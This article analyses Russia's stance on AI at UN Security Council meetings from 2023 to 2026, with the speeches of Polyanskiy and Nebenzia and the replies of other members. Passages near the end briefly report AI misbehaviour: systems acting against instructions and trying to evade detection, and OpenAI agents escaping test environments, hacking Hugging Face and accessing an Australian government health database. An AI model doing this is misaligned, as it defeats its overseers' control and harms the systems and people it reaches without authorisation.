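# Dmitry Polyanskiy and Russia's position on AI at the United Nations

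## Dmitry Polyanskiy and the Security Council meeting of July 2023

Dmitry Polyanskiy is a Russian diplomat who was deputy head of his country's mission to the United Nations in New York from 2018 to 2025. On 18 July 2023 he spoke for Russia at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). He doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, blamed Western governments and companies for most of the danger, and opposed any supranational body to supervise it.

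The Security Council has fifteen members and primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent, and each of them can veto a decision. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. In the General Assembly, all 193 member states have one vote each and none has a veto, but its resolutions are generally not binding. Much of the Council's work is discussion rather than decision-making. At a briefing, such as the AI meeting, invited speakers inform the members and the members make statements, but the Council decides nothing. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the president thanked the speakers after the last statement and closed the meeting at 12.15 p.m., with no vote and no agreed text.

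### Polyanskiy's career

Polyanskiy trained in history and economics. According to *Meet Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's New Top Diplomat to the OSCE in Vienna* (2026), a profile on the Viennese news site Vindobona, he was born in Moscow in 1971, graduated from Moscow State University's Institute of Asian and African Countries in 1993 and joined the Foreign Ministry that year. He served in Tunisia, Germany, Sweden, Austria, Slovenia and Poland, and qualified as an international economist at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy in 2011. After several years working on relations with other former Soviet states and on economic and cultural ties with Taiwan, he went to New York in 2018 as First Deputy Permanent Representative. A presidential decree published on 29 December 2025, quoted in Interfax's *Russian president appoints Dmitry Polyansky as envoy to OSCE* (2025), made him Russia's envoy to the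 Vienna-based Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

Envoys to the Council deliver their government's position, so the views below are Russia's. There is no known interview or article in which Polyanskiy gives a personal opinion of AI. TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* shows that he again spoke as Russia's representative in September 2025, when he warned the Council of an AI race between geopolitical rivals.

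### What Britain and the briefers wanted

Britain held the Security Council's presidency, which rotates monthly, in July 2023. The AI meeting was one of its signature events and part of a larger British campaign. Britain had published a white paper on AI regulation in March and was preparing to host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, told PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, that Britain wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" (*The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, 2023).

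In *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward (2023), circulated a concept note explaining why Britain, which held the Council presidency, had called the meeting and what it wanted discussed. The note described how AI could help, largely in the UN's own work, by monitoring ceasefires in real time, clearing mines more accurately, letting mediators consult large groups of people in local dialects, and forecasting where people will flee. The risks it listed included cyberattacks, the design of weapons of mass destruction, and deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings that a party to a conflict could use to spread fear. Woodward also cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their missions.

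Britain connected this list to the Council in one sentence, reasoning that the Council has a role in considering how new technologies affect its mandate because it has primary responsibility for peace and security. The note's proposals were modest and included no new body or binding rule. Members could hear from experts, affirm international cooperation, and take account of AI in the Council's mandates and resolutions.

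UN Secretary-General António Guterres, one of the briefers, welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI, modelled on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, and he wanted states to conclude a binding ban by 2026 on those that work without human control. He also wanted states to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons. He said an advisory board would report on options for global AI governance by the end of the year.

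Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, made the narrower request that governments learn to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, misuse and safety flaws. He argued that governments cannot hold developers to account without such tests. He also told the Council not to leave AI to the private sector alone.

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, and asked for effective human control of every AI-enabled weapon. He also argued that present AI systems process information without understanding it, and that it is misleading, even irresponsible, for chatbots to say "I think" when there is no "I" inside them.

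### The chatbot's answer

Polyanskiy spoke last of the Council's fifteen members. He thanked Guterres and the briefers and said that Russia attached importance to advanced technology. He then argued that AI was at an early stage, that more about it was unknown than known, and that the choice of the Security Council as a venue was "not obvious to us". He said the British concept note contained no concrete argument linking AI to peace and security, only an assortment of technological trends that could apply to any field.

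To settle the matter he had consulted what he called the primary source. While preparing for the meeting, Polyanskiy said, he had asked artificial intelligence itself whether it was a threat to international peace and security. He did not say which chatbot he had used. He then read out the reply, which began by granting that AI can pose certain threats to peace and security and can also have a positive impact. Three threats followed:

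- AI could help people to build powerful cyberweapons, automate attacks and get around existing defences.
- Autonomous weapons could decide to use force without direct human involvement, with unpredictable consequences, and so worsen armed conflicts.
- AI could produce and spread disinformation, which undermines trust and adds to social and political tension.

Polyanskiy concluded from this that attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace were "somewhat artificial", and that artificial intelligence, as everyone could see, "agrees with us". The pun on "artificial" also works in Russian, and he may have meant the whole passage partly as a joke.

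As an argument, it clearly fails, because the chatbot's answer was, if anything, closest to Britain's position. Asked whether AI threatens international peace and security, the chatbot gave a qualified yes and three examples, one of them about machines that make wars worse. Two of these, cyberattacks and disinformation, also appear in the British concept note that Polyanskiy had just dismissed. The note also warned that widespread use of AI would change how wars are fought.

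A more charitable reading rests on the word "generic". Polyanskiy denied a *generic* connection between AI and threats to peace, which is compatible with a list of three particular dangers, since perhaps each danger is real and belongs with specialists. He went on to say that states were already discussing autonomous weapons and the security of information technology in other UN-related forums, which fits this reading. But he named no forum for disinformation, and a chatbot's list of particular dangers does not amount to a denial of the general link. Even an explicit denial from the chatbot would have been weak support, because its answer depends on the system and the wording of the question, neither of which Polyanskiy gave in full. Zeng had also warned the same meeting against treating such text as anybody's judgment.

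### The charge against the West

Polyanskiy spoke briefly about the need for a scientific discussion of the risks, which he said would probably take years, before taking a harsher tone. He said that whether AI does good or harm depends on who controls it, and that the West, led by the United States, was destroying trust in its own technology. He accused American intelligence services of interfering in large technology companies, manipulating the algorithms that moderate content, and tracking users through features built into hardware and software. He also accused the owners of social networks of teaching algorithms to spread fakes and block inconvenient truths. He concluded that the main source of danger was "the unscrupulous champions of AI among the so-called advanced democracies" rather than AI itself.

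Earlier that morning, France's ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, had accused Russia of disinformation. He warned that generative AI would make information warfare cheap, and cited as current examples the disinformation campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali and those "accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine". Polyanskiy did not answer him or mention Ukraine.

Polyanskiy gave no examples to support his claims about intelligence services, which leaves little to check. The one specific example in this part of the speech was Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He called the company extremist and said it permitted calls for killing Russians, which he presented as hate speech that the West lets AI ignore when the politics suit it. In the Russian-language record of the UN Security Council (2023), the verb is closer to "destroy", and the word "permission" is in quotation marks.

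Meta did give this permission. On 10 March 2022, two weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Reuters reported from internal emails that Meta would temporarily let users in some countries call for violence against Russians and Russian soldiers in the context of the war. In the version published by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Meta gave "death to the Russian invaders" as an example of what it would now allow and said it would still ban credible calls for violence against Russian civilians. The instruction to moderators, which the Cato Institute's *Oversight Board Comment Moderating Wartime Content* quotes, was broader than that example. It covered Russian soldiers, except prisoners of war, and also "Russians" where the context was clearly the invasion.

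The policy's vagueness caused problems immediately. Columbia Journalism Review's *War in Ukraine is the latest platform moderation challenge* (2022) noted that Reuters changed "Russians" in its headline to "invading Russians". In The Malaysian Insight's *UN slams Facebook decision on hate speech* (2022), Agence France-Presse quoted a spokeswoman for the UN human rights office as saying that the unclear policy could feed hate speech against Russians in general. She added that international rules would probably not prohibit calls for violence against people directly engaged in the fighting.

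On 13 March Meta narrowed the guidance. According to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Meta narrows guidance to prohibit calls for death*, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told staff that nobody should ever read it as condoning "violence against Russians in general". He also said that calls to assassinate a head of state were prohibited. Meta had already said that the change applied only to Ukraine.

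Elsewhere, however, Meta's ordinary hate speech rules generally protected Russian soldiers, as a group, from violent speech, according to the Oversight Board's decision *Russian poem* (2022). The decision recounts that in April 2022 Meta removed a post by a user in Latvia who had likened the Russian army to the Nazis and quoted a Soviet war poem with the words "Kill him!". Meta restored the post only after the Board, its independent review body, had taken up the case.

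Polyanskiy exaggerated a real event. For a few days Meta's wording did cover more than soldiers, and Russians were not the only people who worried about it. But Meta had excluded credible calls for violence against civilians from the start, and it had ruled out the broad reading sixteen months before the speech. The episode is also poor evidence about AI. Meta's managers made an exception to a speech policy and emailed it to content moderators, which does not show that anyone taught an algorithm to hate Russians, much less that an intelligence service ordered it.

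### The digital divide

In a calmer passage, Polyanskiy then cited figures on inequality. In Europe, 89 per cent of people have internet access, compared with 25 per cent in low-income countries. A smartphone in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa costs more than 40 per cent of an average month's income, and mobile data in Africa costs more than three times the global average. Fewer than half of the world's governments help their citizens acquire digital skills. Technology billionaires had a combined wealth of $2.1 trillion in 2022.

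Most of this came from Guterres. In the English record, Polyanskiy credits the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, but in Russian he referred to a recently issued report, and his remarks match a policy brief of May 2023, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). Some sentences are nearly identical. At least one detail is wrong, because Guterres wrote that fewer than half of countries *track* digital skills, which is a complaint about missing data, not missing support. The 25 per cent must come from elsewhere, since the brief gives only a figure of 21 per cent, for women in low-income countries.

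These slips do not affect the main point, which Mozambique had also made that morning, that the resources AI needs are very unevenly spread. Guterres argued that because of these gaps, national or regional action would not be enough and cooperation had to be global, with companies and civil society taking part. Polyanskiy shared this diagnosis, including the complaint that governments lag behind private developers, but concluded that states should take the lead in regulating AI. He then rejected supranational oversight and rules that one country imposes on others, and offered Russia's own practice as a contribution.

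### The Russian code of ethics

That contribution was a national code of AI ethics. Polyanskiy said that Russia's major IT companies had developed the code and that foreign organisations could join it. He also said that it created no legal obligations and helped to carry out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

The Russian state was involved in producing the code. *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, reported that a government analytical centre and the Ministry of Economic Development had drafted it jointly with the AI Alliance, an industry association. The first organisations signed it on 26 October 2021 at a Moscow conference that the government helped to sponsor. The AI Alliance's brochure, *AI Ethics Code*, acknowledges state support and lists the Russian Direct Investment Fund, the country's sovereign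 wealth fund, alongside companies such as Yandex and Sber.

The code has six principles. Among them are that human interests come first, that people always remain responsible for what an AI system does, and that developers should be as open as possible about its capabilities and risks. Signatories appoint an ethics officer and may set up ethics commissions. The AI Alliance listed 1,294 signatories on its website in April 2026. The code was an odd choice for a debate on international peace and security because it applies only to civil uses of AI, so a company could follow it fully and still build autonomous weapons.

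Polyanskiy ended a combative speech mildly, with a principle that few people in the room would have disputed. He said that no AI system should cast doubt on "the moral and intellectual autonomy of human beings". He asked developers to assess the dangers of their systems regularly and to keep those dangers as small as possible. This left the assessment to the developers, although he had complained a few minutes earlier that governments leave too much to private companies.

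Three of Russia's claims that morning were about how the UN should handle AI. The first was that the Security Council was the wrong place to discuss AI in general, because nobody had yet shown how the technology itself threatens peace. The second was that no body above states should supervise AI, and that no state or group of states should impose its own rules beyond its borders. The third was that specialised forums already deal with military AI, and the Council should not duplicate their work.

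## Whether the Security Council should deal with AI

At four meetings between July 2023 and September 2026, Russia objected to the Security Council's taking up AI as a general subject. Its conclusion hardly moved, but its reasons did:

- In July 2023 Polyanskiy argued that too little was known about AI, that nobody had shown a concrete link between it and threats to peace, and that specialised forums were already discussing its military side.
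- In December 2024 Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, added that AI was a global issue and that the UN structure for AI outlined at the Summit of the Future three months earlier left the Council out.
- In September 2025 Polyanskiy said that AI as a general topic did not fit the Council's mandate and that the West had too many seats there. Russia's mission returned to the second complaint in September 2026.

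Some of these reasons could lose force over time. The claim that too little is known about AI weakens as people learn more, and the claim that other forums are handling it holds only while those forums do their work. The complaint about Western seats doesn't depend on facts about AI, and would stand until someone reformed the Council.

### Allies and critics in 2023

At the first meeting, Brazil and Ghana shared some of Russia's doubts about whether the Security Council should deal with AI. In the Council's official record, the position of Brazil's ambassador is the closest to Polyanskiy's. He argued that it was premature to see AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, because developers had built it mostly for civilian purposes and its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. He warned members not to "overly securitize" the topic by concentrating the discussion in the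 Council, and he considered the General Assembly the best place for a structured, long-term discussion. Ghana similarly said that work on principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because every UN member had an equal stake in the technology.

Neither country accepted the rest of Russia's case. Brazil was certain that AI would have military uses with consequences for peace. It cited news that AI could devise new poisonous compounds within hours, and it wanted the Council to stay ready to respond to incidents. Ghana was worried about autonomous weapons and about terrorist groups in Africa that might be experimenting with AI and drones. In effect, both countries wanted the Assembly to work out principles and the Council to deal with dangers as they appeared. This position is stronger than Russia's because it would still hold if a link between AI and conflict were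 found.

Four European members wanted the Council to do more. Britain said AI could upset strategic stability and help states and non-state groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Malta saw an "anticipatory role" for the Council and wanted it to push for strong AI governance. Albania thought the Council could help promote standards of responsible state behaviour and monitor risks. Switzerland said the Council had a responsibility to watch for threats from AI but should follow the General Assembly's lead on the legal framework, a position close to Brazil's.

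China's reply is the most awkward for Russia, because China, also a permanent member, shared Russia's premise but drew a different conclusion. The Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, agreed that AI was at an early stage of development but suggested that the Council study in depth how AI was being used in conflicts and what effect it had there. He also recalled that China had raised the subject with members in 2021, at an informal meeting on emerging technologies during its presidency.

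China had the better argument in this disagreement. The British meeting only involved hearing from people who study AI, and ignorance about a technology is a poor reason to refuse that, even if it is a good reason not to write binding rules. The United Arab Emirates argued the opposite of Russia, that states should set rules before a crisis forces them to. Polyanskiy himself expected a proper scientific assessment to take years. If he was right, a Council that waited for it could easily miss the period when its members might still prevent harm.

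Polyanskiy spoke last, after other members had already given examples of the link he said was missing: AI-designed poisons, automated cyberattacks and terrorist recruitment. He did not address these examples and directed his complaint at Britain's concept note, which had little detail on this point.

Polyanskiy's argument about existing forums is harder to dismiss. He said that duplicating their work would be counterproductive, and a Council that began writing rules on autonomous weapons might well interfere with the talks in Geneva, where many more states take part. But the Council doesn't write rules at a briefing, so there was little work to duplicate. The United States also said that the Council already had experience with dual-use (civilian and military) technology, and that success came from working with many actors, through the Council and other UN bodies.

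### Nebenzia's two additions

The Council returned to AI on 19 December 2024 under the American presidency, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. The UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) records that Nebenzia found the American concept note "quite entertaining" and accused Washington of designing rules that would bind others but not itself. He then said that Russia did not regard the Council as the right platform for AI "as a subject", because the subject was global and states should not confine the debate to fifteen members.

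Nobody had proposed confining AI to the Council. Blinken had just listed two General Assembly resolutions, a treaty, a network of safety institutes and a set of guidelines for armed forces, all outside the Council. Slovenia described the Council's role as complementary to the Assembly's. A global subject can also fall within the Council's remit. Blinken noted that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, which are also global, and argued that it had to do the same with AI if it wanted to keep its responsibility for peace. He went further than most supporters of a Council role when he said that members should help to set and "eventually enforce" international norms on AI. This probably gave Russia better grounds for suspicion than anything Britain had proposed in 2023.

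Nebenzia's second addition was factually accurate. World leaders had agreed in September 2024 on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, neither of which belongs to the Council. But the agreement was a General Assembly resolution, and the Assembly cannot take away a responsibility that the UN Charter gives to the Council. Guyana cited the same agreement but drew the opposite conclusion, urging the Council to consider how it could advance such recommendations for the sake of peace and security.

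Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the American presidency's briefers, told the Council that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He also said that predictions of a flood of AI-made disinformation had been overblown. This gave Russia a better argument for keeping AI off the agenda, but Nebenzia, its ambassador, said instead that growing technological inequality was one of the main threats in the development of AI, "including the threats to international peace and security". Seventeen months earlier, Polyanskiy had called attempts to draw a general link between AI and such threats artificial. Nebenzia drew such a link, although his concern was who has the technology rather than what it can do.

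Russia was also more isolated by December 2024. Brazil and Ghana had left the Council at the end of 2023, and no other member argued that the Council was the wrong place to deal with AI. France wanted it to consider AI in peacekeeping and in monitoring sanctions. Slovenia said the risks were already real, and cited reports that AI was being used to identify targets in densely populated parts of Gaza, with many civilian casualties. Mozambique saw a "crucial role" for the Council. China said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but did not say which part of the UN.

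### The October 2024 statement

Two months before Nebenzia spoke, Russia agreed to a text that fits poorly with his position. In October 2024 Switzerland, which held the Council presidency, organised a briefing on scientific developments, and the Council issued a presidential statement, S/PRST/2024/6. A presidential statement does not bind states as a resolution can, but all fifteen members must agree to it.

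Switzerland told the December meeting that in the text the Council had expressed its determination to take more systematic account of scientific advances that could affect international peace and security. Japan also referred to the October briefing when it argued that the Council must consider such developments systematically.

Russia can partly reconcile the statement with its speeches. The statement concerns science in general, and taking account of an advance is a smaller task than governing it. Members could discuss AI-guided drones when they discuss a particular war, and still leave AI "as a subject" to others. This position is coherent and compatible with Nebenzia's wording, but it does not support the claim that any such discussion is premature. The Council has promised to follow scientific advances systematically, which it can hardly do if it waits until scientists have finished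 assessing them.

### The AI race

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September 2025, called an open debate on AI, where states outside the Council could also speak. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired it. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, one stated aim was to consider what role the Council might play.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told members that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions and avoid harming people. He said that in the worst case humans could irreversibly lose control of AI, and that states should plan for this even if the probability was small. The United Nations press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, reports in its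 opening sentence that speakers feared the misuse or military use of AI could pose an existential threat.

Polyanskiy also spoke of existential risk, but attributed it to rivalry between states. TASS reported that he said states trying to outpace geopolitical rivals by rapidly advancing a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" could endanger humanity, as the arms race had. He presumably meant the United States. In the same speech, he said it was too early to raise the issue in the Security Council and proposed that states discuss the military aspects of AI in inclusive forums, such as a UN working group open to every member.

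Whether the two claims fit together depends partly on the objection to the Council. One can consistently think that a danger is grave and that a particular body is the wrong one to deal with it. If the danger comes from rivalry between great powers, their public accusations against each other in the Council may even make it worse. The comparison with the arms race gives this some support, since Washington and Moscow negotiated their main nuclear arms limits with each other and not in the Council.

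Polyanskiy's claim that it is "too early" for the Council to discuss AI fits poorly with his comparison to an arms race. A race gets worse with delay, because each side gains by moving while the other waits. If states are already rushing ahead with something they cannot control, the time to talk is before they get much further. The comparison also brings AI closer to the Council's mandate than almost any other description would, because Article 26 of the UN Charter makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, though it has made little use of that power. Polyanskiy could have kept the warning and the objection to the venue without the claim about timing.

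Polyanskiy's position has changed since 2023, but the change is easy to overstate. In 2023 he used the word "hypothetical" only for AI's impact on political processes, and he read out a list of three threats without disputing any of them. He also said then that the main source of danger was the people promoting AI rather than the technology itself, and his later warning about rival governments is consistent with that view. However, in 2023 he denied that AI in general was connected with threats to peace. By 2025 he was describing such a connection, based on the overall pace of AI development rather than any single weapon.

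### The September 2026 meeting

France brought AI back to the Council on 23 September 2026, during the week when world leaders gather for the General Assembly. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot presided. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists four briefers: Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts openly available AI models. All four said that AI's rapid development brought risks and regulatory challenges.

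Some of the warnings were specific. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio said that systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Amodei warned that AI could be used to develop biological weapons, and that its abilities might grow faster than its developers could control them. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described warnings that AI might soon be able to improve itself. Company executives have an interest in how governments regulate them, so their forecasts deserve some caution. But after this meeting it would be difficult to say, as Polyanskiy had in 2023, that nobody had offered a concrete argument connecting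 AI with security.

It is less clear whether the proposed remedies need the Security Council. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what such systems can do. Regulators and technical bodies could do most of this work, so Brazil's earlier preference for a wider forum looks reasonable.

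Amodei's first proposal is a better candidate for Council action. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to verify what advanced systems can do. There is a similar precedent in resolution 1540, which the Council, including Russia, adopted unanimously in 2004. It required every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. No other UN body could have imposed that duty on all states at once, and this is probably the strongest practical case for keeping the Council involved.

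Russia's deputy representative, whose name Xinhua gives in Chinese as 亚历山大·列普金, began by saying that AI's risks needed to be minimised. According to Shang and Tan, he said the first step was to ensure human control over what AI does. He said states should decide such controls at national level, and any international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. This is much closer to an argument about who may regulate AI than to Polyanskiy's doubt in 2023 that the Council had anything to discuss.

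Other permanent members also held very different positions. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said that the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause.

### Western seats

In September 2026, Russia's mission also objected that the predominance of Western countries on the Council posed a high risk, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), an article from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The mission argued that these countries wanted to entrench their lead in AI and would try to impose a self-serving approach on everyone else at the expense of more inclusive forums.

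Part of this is true. In December 2024 five of the Council's fifteen members (Britain, France, Malta, Switzerland and the United States) were Western on a strict count, whereas the UN's Western group, including the United States, makes up about 15 per cent of all member states. The choice of speakers has been even more lopsided, and a delegate from Africa or Latin America could fairly conclude that the Council hears about AI mostly from those who build it. Britain, the United States, South Korea and France called the four meetings, where outside experts and executives gave ten briefings. All but one, given by Yi Zeng in 2023, came from people at companies or universities in the United States and Canada.

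Western members could not have imposed an approach to AI through the Council on their own in December 2024. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five Western members had only eight votes even with Japan, Slovenia and South Korea, and Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution. Russia is better protected against unwelcome rules on AI in the Security Council than in the General Assembly, where it has no veto. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, remarked after the 2025 debate that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. That is a fair criticism of the Council as a forum for AI, but Russia is one of the five states that benefit from that membership.

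### What the Council has adopted

As of early December 2026 there was no known Security Council resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI. The October 2024 statement covers science as a whole. The December 2024 meeting, like the first, ended without a text to vote on. In December 2025 four members issued a joint statement on AI, but they spoke only for themselves, so it is weak evidence of what all fifteen members would accept.

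Russia has not tried very hard to stop the Security Council from discussing AI. Whether to hold a meeting is a procedural question, so nine members can decide it and none can veto it. A member that objects can still ask for a vote to put its opposition on record. Russia made no such request in 2023 or 2024, according to the official records. The Council adopted its agenda without a vote, and Russia's representative then argued that AI should not be on it. Any member that wants another meeting on AI can hold one when its turn in the presidency comes. Russia could, however, block a resolution or a presidential statement.

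## Whether international AI rules should stand above states

Near the end of his speech in July 2023, Polyanskiy explained how Russia thought the world should regulate AI. In the UN Security Council's official record, the position has five parts:

- Governments should lead in developing rules for AI.
- Any rules that the industry writes for itself should comply with the laws of the countries where the companies operate.
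- There should be no supranational oversight bodies for AI.
- No state should impose its norms extraterritorially, that is, on people or companies outside its territory.
- Universal agreements are possible only through respectful dialogue among sovereign states on an equal footing, with regard for the legitimate interests of everyone taking part.

Russia's position still allows international law on AI. States could agree on common standards, report accidents to each other or sign a treaty, as long as each of them consented. Russia objects to an authority that could supervise AI inside a country without asking its government each time.

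Russia supports a coordinating role for the UN in AI. In December 2024, Nebenzia told the Security Council that Russia saw this role as a counterweight to "non-inclusive formats with politicized agendas". In September 2025, according to the UN transcript, Polyanskiy asked members not to mistake Russia's view of the Security Council for its view of the whole UN, which he said can and should coordinate AI development.

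### What Guterres had in mind

Polyanskiy was answering the call for a new UN entity, which Guterres had welcomed two hours earlier. The entity would, among other things, "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Guterres had named the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN's climate panel as models.

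These bodies have very different powers. The climate panel reviews research and cannot give orders. The aviation organisation sets standards, but governments can notify it that their own rules differ. The atomic energy agency has the strongest powers, because its inspectors check nuclear material in countries that have accepted its safeguards. Russia belongs to all three, though as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it chooses which of its civilian facilities to offer for inspection. Guterres's proposal could therefore have meant anything from a scientific report to an inspectorate, and Russia's objection applies only to the inspectorate. Polyanskiy didn't say which he thought Guterres was proposing.

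Events in 2026 exposed a gap in Russia's position. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

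If Australia wants to prevent a repeat, Polyanskiy's principles allow it to apply Australian law to whatever OpenAI does in Australia. But the useful precautions concern how the company tests its agents, which is mostly decided in the United States. Australia would be imposing its norms extraterritorially if it tried to regulate those tests, and an international inspectorate that did so without American consent would be supranational. That leaves Australia with American law or an agreement that Washington is willing to sign. Most countries are in the same position, including nearly all the developing countries whose interests Russia says it defends.

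Russia could reply that states can consent to strict controls. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that agreements on AI have to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers were working on ways to verify compliance through software and hardware. Verification doesn't require a body above states. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites. A similar arrangement for AI would satisfy all five of Polyanskiy's conditions, but Russia did not propose one in its Council speeches from 2023 to 2025.

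It is also not entirely clear what the ban on extraterritorial norms covers. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. One could equally call this extraterritorial or an application of Polyanskiy's own rule that companies must obey the law where they operate. He gave no example that shows which interpretation he intended.

### The American resolution and NtechLab

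In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI, which the United States had drafted. It covers only civilian uses and does not bind states. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the Council in 2025 that 120 states had co-sponsored it and all 193 had joined the consensus. He also said that states should design, test and deploy AI in line with the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and should not use it to undermine peace or repress human rights.

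Russia could accept the resolution without giving up anything, since it created no oversight body. Joining a consensus only means not formally objecting, so it is weak evidence of enthusiasm.

Nine months later Nebenzia used the resolution to criticize the United States, which had helped write it. He quoted its language about a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" and said that Washington was meanwhile getting rid of competitors. He said the US Bureau of Industry and Security had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies on 11 December 2024. One was NtechLab, a facial-recognition firm whose developers had once beaten a Google team in a competition run by the University of Washington.

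Nebenzia left out the American reasons. The bureau restricted exports to the companies on human rights grounds, because the Russian authorities had used facial recognition against peaceful protesters. The European Court of Human Rights gave independent support to this concern in July 2023, two weeks before Polyanskiy's speech. It ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom police identified and arrested with the help of facial recognition after he staged a peaceful solo protest in the Moscow metro. The court could still hear the case because the events took place in 2019, before Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

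The charge of hypocrisy is weak as Nebenzia put it. A government can support fair competition and still refuse to supply companies that it believes are helping the police find protesters, and the same resolution contains the commitment on human rights. But the resolution does not make the United States the judge of who has broken it. American export controls also apply to companies in third countries that resell American goods. Nebenzia complained about lost business instead of raising this point, but it is a much better example of extraterritorial rules than anything in Polyanskiy's 2023 speech.

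The court's judgment also bears on Polyanskiy's third principle. It is a rare case of a body above states ruling on how a government, in this case Russia's, used AI. If national authorities alone decide what is acceptable, a protester who objects to how the police use facial recognition has to complain to the state that employs the police.

### The Chinese resolution

Russia was much happier with resolution 78/311, which China led and the Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. It deals with capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology that AI requires. Pakistan's defence minister called it the first multilaterally agreed blueprint for this. Nebenzia said Russia had helped draft the resolution as a member of a like-minded group that China had set up, and that the text matched the priorities of Russia's AI strategy.

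He then said Russia would contribute technical assistance, joint projects, and a network linking the national AI associations of the BRICS countries (a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) with those of other interested states.

This resolution shows what Russia means by cooperation among equals: governments offer each other help without inspecting one another. Such help is valuable to a country with few engineers and little computing power. But it does not address the danger Polyanskiy described in 2025, when he said that states were racing to develop a technology without a matching effort to make it safe. A country that receives training and equipment is still exposed to what the leading developers do.

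### The Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, went further. Guterres told the Council that December that states had committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and had requested options for financing AI in developing countries. He called the compact "the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance".

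That description omits the amendment to the pact that Russia proposed at the summit. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, introduced it on the morning of the adoption. It stated that intergovernmental decisions should drive the UN's work and that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia, but China did not. The Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote, and Russia said it was distancing itself from the consensus.

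The amendment would have changed little in law, because Article 2(7) of the UN Charter already bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action. Russia presumably repeated the rule for political reasons. If the pact had included the sentence, any government could have cited it against UN work on, for example, how its police use facial recognition.

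The vote damages Russia's claim to speak for the Global South. African governments share many of its complaints about unequal access to AI, and Sierra Leone and Somalia both pressed them in the Council in 2025. But when Russia asked for an extra guarantee of sovereignty, an African state led the effort to set it aside. The result shows that the 143 states valued the agreement more than the guarantee, though it doesn't prove that they disliked the wording. Many of them probably just wanted to save a text that had taken months to negotiate.

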